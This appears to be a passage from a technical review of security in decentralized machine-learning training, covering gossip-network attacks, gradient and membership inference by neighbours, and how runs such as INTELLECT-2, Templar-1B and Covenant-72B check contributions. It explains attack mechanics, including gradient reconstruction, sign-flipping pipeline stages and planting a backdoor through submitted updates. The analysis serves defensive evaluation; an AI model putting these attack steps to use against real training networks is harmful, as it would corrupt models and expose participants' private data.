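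Adaptive attackers who controlled 30% of the nodes at any time had to corrupt new ones within about 40 milliseconds to push coverage below two thirds. When they took 100 milliseconds, coverage approached 92%, because messages could also reach nodes that the attackers had released.

Attackers can also exploit rules for disconnecting bad peers. GossipSub, the protocol Ethereum uses, scores peers by how reliably they forward messages. It disconnected nodes that dropped every message but not those that dropped every second one, and coverage for the dropped messages fell to about 65% in small networks. Even without an attack, the default settings disconnected honest peers when messages were sent once every 100 seconds, and coverage fell to nearly 10% in networks of up to 200 nodes. Training runs with long steps might therefore need different settings.

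The study did not involve training, so its results do not show how well a network protects models. A blockchain node needs only one honest path to the sender, because a signature proves that a message is genuine. A node that averages models needs most of its inputs to be honest, or at least a limit on each input's influence. If 30% of nodes are Byzantine and a node has eight random neighbours, the chance that all eight are Byzantine is about 1 in 15,000, but the chance that Byzantine models outnumber honest ones, including the node's own, is about 6%. Li and colleagues also start from a finished network, so they do not test how attackers might manipulate peer sampling while the network forms.

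### What a neighbour can infer about private data

A malicious neighbour can also follow the protocol exactly and study the models it receives. *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (2019) pointed out that a node's parameters from two consecutive rounds can reveal information about its data. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) examined this risk in detail, mostly for plain gossip averaging on fixed networks.

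In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a node trained on a particular example by checking how well the node's model predicts the example's label. Gossip makes this easier than training with a server, because a node's model reflects its own data more than that of distant nodes until all the models agree. In random networks of 36 nodes, the attack became less successful as the number of neighbours per node increased from 3 to 6, 12 and 24.

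More neighbours also let an attacker see more models, which enables a stronger attack. Suppose a victim averages the values 5.0, 4.8 and 5.2, takes a gradient step and sends 4.9. An attacker that received the same three values knows the victim started from 5.0. With a step size of 0.1, the victim's gradient was 1.0. The attacker can then search for training data that would produce this gradient. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images from batches of 16 in this way. The attack works whenever the attacker receives all the models that went into the victim's average, as every peer does on a fully connected network.

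The dense connections that help robustness therefore make membership inference harder but gradient recovery easier. Gradient recovery depends mostly on how many neighbours the attacker has, which is hard to limit when nodes choose their own connections. A central coordinator could set limits, but Pasquini and colleagues warn that a malicious coordinator could give itself as much power as a malicious server. These attacks don't matter for BTARD because its training data is public.

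Robust aggregation can add to the exposure. In an echo attack, the attacker sends back an estimate of the victim's own contribution, which makes the victim's model overfit the victim's data. The gap between accuracy on training data and on new data was about ten times as large for the victim as for other nodes. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack against ClippedGossip, clipping tended to make the leak worse, because a node that learns less from others has a model that depends more on its own data. They did not test other robust rules.

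They did not test RPEL either, but its random samples offer only partial protection. RPEL limits how many models a node requests but not how many requests it answers, so a Byzantine node could ask all 99 others for their models in every round and see as much as in all-to-all exchange. To recover a gradient, it would also need to know which 15 models the victim had combined. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible samples, but RPEL's threat model assumes that attackers know which one the victim drew.

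Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the average of several models, but an attacker with two identities can still recover a victim's model. One identity obtains an average that includes the victim's model, the other obtains an average over the same nodes without the victim, and the attacker computes the victim's model from the two averages. Secure aggregation also prevents honest nodes from using most robust rules, because it hides the individual models from them. The running sums in ring all-reduce cause the same problem.

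## Open training runs over the internet: what protects them in practice

Several groups have trained language models over the internet on computers that belong to different owners. They protect the model mainly by choosing who may take part, checking the work or paying only for useful contributions. Four of the runs below have full technical reports. None of the four used Krum, a median or a trimmed mean, although two equalised the lengths of the updates. The reports don't describe any test in which someone attacked the run.

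In an early run, described in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021), 40 volunteers trained a language model. Each computer accumulated gradients at its own pace, and the group averaged them once it had processed enough examples in total. The software divides the work according to each machine's speed and connection. Similar machines use butterfly all-reduce, while a machine with a very fast connection can become a parameter server. In tests with several hundred volunteers, most rounds had at least one participant with network trouble, so the software can also average in small groups that change from one exchange to the next. With 64 peers in groups of four, three exchanges give everybody the full average, and a peer that disconnects disrupts only its own group. But a false gradient would enter its group's average and reach everyone through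 the later exchanges.

The table lists five later runs, as their developers describe them.

| Run | Parameters | Who could join | Main check on contributions | Who remained trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Approved providers | Approval of members | All participants |
| Templar-1B (2025) | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Scoring by validators, equal update lengths | Leading validator, cloud storage |
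| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Anyone, to generate text | Partial recomputation | Training cluster, validators, relays, coordinator |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Screened providers | Screening of members | Screened providers |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Anyone with enough hardware | Scoring by a validator, limits on update length | Validator, cloud storage |

### Approved participants: INTELLECT-1 and Psyche

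*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run by the company Prime Intellect with 30 computing providers and up to 14 nodes at a time. The run used DiLoCo, in which every node trains its own copy of the model for many steps before communicating. Each node took 100 steps in about 38 minutes, then computed a pseudo-gradient, the difference between the model it started from and the one it ended with. The nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients by ring all-reduce, with each number rounded to 8 bits for transmission.

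The safeguards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe deal with faults. The nodes communicated over a private network. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any that stayed silent for six seconds. When 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, the developers restarted from a saved copy of the model. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), an outside survey, also describes these features as fault tolerance.

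The rounding step clips values more than six standard deviations from the mean of each block of numbers, but this does not limit an attacker. The sender computes the mean and standard deviation from its own numbers, so multiplying the whole block by 1,000 also multiplies the limits by 1,000. A dishonest provider could also have replaced a running sum, as in any unprotected ring. The run therefore relied on the honesty of its approved providers.

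Nous Research took a similar approach in the first phase of Psyche, a training network coordinated through the Solana blockchain. In *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the company said it would screen computing providers at first and open the network later. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, some nodes act as witnesses and use Bloom filters to verify the results they receive. A Bloom filter is a compact record that shows whether an item probably belongs to a set, so it can help establish which results arrived but not whether a gradient is correct. If too few witnesses remain, training pauses until more nodes join.

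Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the 40-billion-parameter run as proof that training over ordinary internet connections works at large scale. This claim does not cover resistance to attack.

### Keeping gradients on trusted machines: INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect opened its next run, *INTELLECT-2*, to anyone. The run used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B. Contributors' computers generated answers to mathematics and programming problems but did not compute any gradients. A trusted cluster used the answers to update the model. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so the outside machines did roughly four fifths of the total computation.

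A contributor sends each answer with a compact record of the model's internal values, taken every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A trusted validator runs the finished answer through the model and compares its own values with the record. This check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. It tolerates small numerical differences between GPUs, which would make BTARD's audits fail because they compare exact hashes.

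Other checks address ways to save work:

- A public seed determines which problems a contributor gets, so it cannot pick easy ones.
- If an answer stops before the maximum length, the model must have given the end of the answer a probability above 0.1 at that point.
- A contributor could write answers with a smaller model and then run them through the correct one to produce valid records. The validator looks for the unusual pattern of token probabilities that this leaves.

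If an answer file fails, the system rejects it, penalises the contributor financially and removes it from the run.

The checks on rewards are weaker. Contributors' machines run the programs that test code answers, then report the resulting rewards. The listed checks cover only the rewards' range and the file format. On their own, these checks would not stop a contributor from generating an answer as required and then reporting a reward of 1 when the answer is wrong.

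INTELLECT-2 is a server design with verified inputs. It depends on trusted relay servers to distribute the model and on a central coordinator to assign tasks. Its developers rejected direct exchange between contributors partly because it would reveal contributors' network addresses and expose them to attack.

Preliminary experiments also showed that sabotage would be hard to recognise from its effects. Larger models became unstable and collapsed without attackers, and a software tool meant to speed up training caused a collapse regardless of model size.

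### Scoring updates: Templar-1B and Covenant-72B

Templar-1B let anyone submit pseudo-gradients. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its scoring system, Gauntlet. A validator computes the model's loss on a random batch before and after applying a scaled-down version of a peer's update. The score is the drop in loss, so an update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498 scores 0.002. These scores vary greatly from round to round, so the validator ranks the peers it has tested and keeps a long-term rating for each.

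A peer could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own data. An honest peer's update should usually lower the loss more on that data than on random data, while a copied update should show no consistent difference. The validator tracks this difference over time and multiplies the result by the peer's rating, which pushes a copier's score towards zero.

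Quicker checks test whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a small sample of the peer's parameters matches the validator's model. Each failure cuts the peer's score by a quarter, so five in a row leave 24% of it. All peers then average the updates from the 15 peers with the highest scores.

The validator's loss test resembles those in UBAR and Basil, but it draws on the full training set, so one node's unusual data cannot mislead it. Unlike BTARD's audits, the test does not require a single correct update, so peers may use more data or better settings, and the payments encourage them to do so. An attacker could use this freedom to train on the assigned data plus examples that plant a backdoor, and the update would still lower the loss on ordinary text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring system.

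They also acknowledge that a single bad update can do damage before the peer's score falls. Validators could test only five peers per round, so a contributor among the top 15 faced a loss test at most once every three rounds on average. To limit the damage, the peers scale all updates to the same length before averaging them. They then keep only the sign of each coordinate of the average and move every parameter by the same amount. An attacker can still determine the sign of coordinates where the other updates nearly cancel. If the others add up to 0.02 and the attacker contributes −0.03, the sum becomes −0.01 and the parameter takes a full step in the wrong direction.

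The developers say that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers in practice, but they give no figures. Their simulations tested two non-malicious peers, one with twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet for a much larger run on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in a round and 16.9 contributed to the model, with a maximum of 20. The paper does not break down the rejected submissions into attacks, errors and weak updates. The system scaled updates relative to their median length, so an unusually long one could not dominate the average.

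The finished model did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. Open membership therefore did not prevent useful training, but it is unknown how well the run would have withstood a determined attacker.

### What a robust rule sees after many local steps

Covenant's peers trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, between exchanges, which can make honest updates more alike. Suppose each step moves the model by 1 in a direction common to all peers, plus independent noise of length 10. After 30 steps, the common part has length 30 and the noise about 55, so the noise has fallen from ten times the length of the common part to less than twice. As with worker momentum, only the noise shrinks relative to the common part, because differences that come from the peers' data grow as fast as the common part does.

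Long gaps also make audits require more work. To recompute one update, an auditor would have to repeat 20 minutes of work on eight GPUs. It would also need the running averages that the peer's optimiser had built up in earlier rounds, which take up hundreds of gigabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model. Gauntlet's loss test needs only the update itself and a few small batches.

Compression changes the updates even more. Covenant used SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). A peer divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each, rounded to 2 bits. It keeps a buffer of what it has not sent and adds most of that to the next update. This reduces the data more than 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes per peer.

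Most entries in a compressed update are therefore zero, so the usual robust rules can discard useful values. For an example that is not in the reports, suppose 3 of 20 peers send 0.8 for a coordinate and the other 17 send nothing. The mean is 0.12, but the median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops three values at each end. Unless at least half the peers choose the same coordinate, the median loses the value even without an attack. The peers will not send it again, because they have already removed it from their buffers.

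Krum has a different weakness. If two honest updates of length 1 have no nonzero coordinates in common, their squared distance is 2. An all-zero update has a squared distance of only 1 from each. A Byzantine peer could therefore send zeros, Krum would select that update, and the model would stop learning.

Limiting the length of updates still works after compression, but it does not limit their direction. Suppose 16 honest updates of length 1 each contribute 0.3 in a common direction, for a total of 4.8. Four colluding attackers could send updates of length 1 in the opposite direction and cancel 4 of that. Such updates would raise the loss, so Gauntlet should lower the attackers' scores once it tests them, but the length limit does not prevent the damage before then.

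Equal lengths therefore fall short of the server guarantee, because false updates would move the average even if all honest updates were identical.

### Who controls the validator

Gauntlet removes the need to approve participants, but it gives the validator much of the power of a parameter server. In Templar-1B, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the 15 updates for everyone to average and supplied the saved models that new peers started from. A dishonest validator could have selected only its allies' updates. Other validators influenced the payments, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that later versions could divide the remaining tasks among validators too. All updates passed through cloud storage, so an outage there could have halted training.

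Payments discourage bad work only if they depend on quality. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from all active subnets of the Bittensor network, which are separate markets for different tasks. The amount a participant had at stake strongly predicted its earnings, while its performance had only a weak effect. This result covers the whole network and does not measure how well Gauntlet scored updates.

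Control over payments later led to a public dispute. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (April 2026) reported that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter run, was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network and suspending token payments to the company's subnets. Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, denied that he could suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

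### When participants hold only part of the model

Every Covenant peer had to hold the whole model, which ruled out anyone with only a few GPUs. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the model between participants on Bittensor, with validators measuring what each contributes. Models are usually divided this way using pipeline parallelism, in which each machine runs a stage of a few layers and passes its results, called activations, to the next. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients travel back through the stages.

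A Byzantine stage can corrupt both the activations it sends forward and the gradients it sends back. Suppose three stages multiply their input by 2, 1 and 0.5. An input of 1 produces activations of 2 and 2, then a prediction of 1. If the correct answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the last stage's weight is −2, so that weight should increase. If the middle stage is Byzantine and sends −2 instead of 2, the prediction becomes −1 and the last stage computes a gradient of 6. The last stage then lowers its weight by three times the amount it should have raised it, even though it followed the protocol. The middle stage can also send a false gradient back to the first stage and corrupt that stage's weight too.

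Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested both kinds of attack and found that the attacks could stop language models from converging. An earlier version, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), describes how the attacker flips the signs of activations during the forward pass and replaces gradients with random noise during the backward pass. Both versions assume that the first and last stages are honest because they hold the data and the labels.

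Robust aggregation cannot be used in a single pipeline, because each stage receives only one set of activations per batch and there are no others to compare it with. Lu and colleagues add that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so averages are a less useful reference. They propose a method that they claim detects every attack in the training step where it occurs, after which training continues without the malicious stage.

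Running several pipelines in parallel provides more values to compare, but attackers at different stages can corrupt different pipelines. Suppose ten pipelines have four stages each, and one machine at every stage is Byzantine. Then 10% of the machines are malicious, but if each belongs to a different pipeline, they can corrupt 40% of the gradients at every stage. With eight stages and machines assigned at random, 10% Byzantine machines would affect about 57% of pipelines on average, so a robust rule would receive mostly corrupted gradients even though most machines are honest.

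*SENTINEL* checks the signals sent between stages before they reach the next honest machine. Its developers trained a model this way across 128 machines in different locations. All traffic between stages passes through designated verifier nodes, so the protection depends on those nodes being honest.
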